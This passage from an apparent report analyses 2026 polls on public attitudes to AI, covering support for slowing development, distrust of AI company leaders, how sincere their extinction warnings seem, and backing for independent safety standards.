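Most people favour slower development when pollsters ask them directly. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, 55 percent said slowing AI down would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (8 October 2026). Support for a complete stop depends on the choices offered. Politico asked respondents to choose between a pause and continued development, and 48 percent chose the pause while 31 percent chose continued development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its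 safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Some people who chose Politico's pause might have preferred a slowdown if that had been an option.

This is consistent with Menon and Zhang's finding that reading about a date did not change people's views on policy. They tested whether a text changes support for policies such as retraining and a basic income, while the pollsters measured how many people already support safety rules. Most people could want stricter rules without any particular warning having persuaded them.

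### Believing the warning, distrusting the company

Quinnipiac also asked Americans how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. 3 percent had a lot of trust, 21 percent had some, 29 percent had not much and 45 percent had none, so 74 percent had little or no trust. In the same poll, 73 percent were concerned about human survival. These two shares add up to 147 percent, so at least 47 percent of respondents must have given both answers.

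Distrust of AI companies therefore doesn't stop people from fearing those companies' products, and it may well increase their fear. A passenger who thinks an airline is careless will worry more about a report of engine trouble, even if the report comes from the airline.

The distrust also existed before September. In a May 2026 CBS News and YouGov poll, large majorities thought AI companies were promoting AI to gain power and to replace human workers (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). Smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted to advance science and make everyday tasks easier.

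Politico asked more directly in its poll whether the warnings were sincere. About half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity really believe it, while 26 percent said the warnings are marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Suspicion was less common among the public than coverage such as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) might suggest. The article reported that Hubinger's post was widely seen as either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" before Anthropic's share listing.

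If the two polls describe roughly the same public and people had the same leaders in mind, we can combine the results. If half of Americans think the leaders are sincere and 74 percent don't trust them, then at least 24 percent think the leaders are sincere and still distrust them. This position is coherent, since anyone who accepts Coxon's accusation against the companies should trust the leaders less because their fear is sincere.

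Sincerity is only one part of perceived credibility, since someone can think Amodei is honest and still doubt that he knows what will happen. Politico also asked about AI leaders, so its result doesn't show what people thought of Coxon, who had just given up his job, or Hubinger, who runs a research team rather than a company. Nor does it show whether people trusted Hubinger more or less because he gave a number, "more than 10%". The experiments on stated uncertainty would help to predict that effect.

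Some commentators also thought the warnings deserved attention even though they distrusted the people giving them. A columnist for The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, was certain that Anthropic's warning was "an op", meaning a deliberate manipulation. He compared it to Taco Bell announcing a burrito by describing what it would do to customers' intestines. But he still thought people should take the concerns seriously, even if Anthropic had raised them for bad reasons.

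People who fear AI but don't trust the companies have a reason to want somebody else in charge of safety. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and in CBS's May poll two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure people use AI appropriately.
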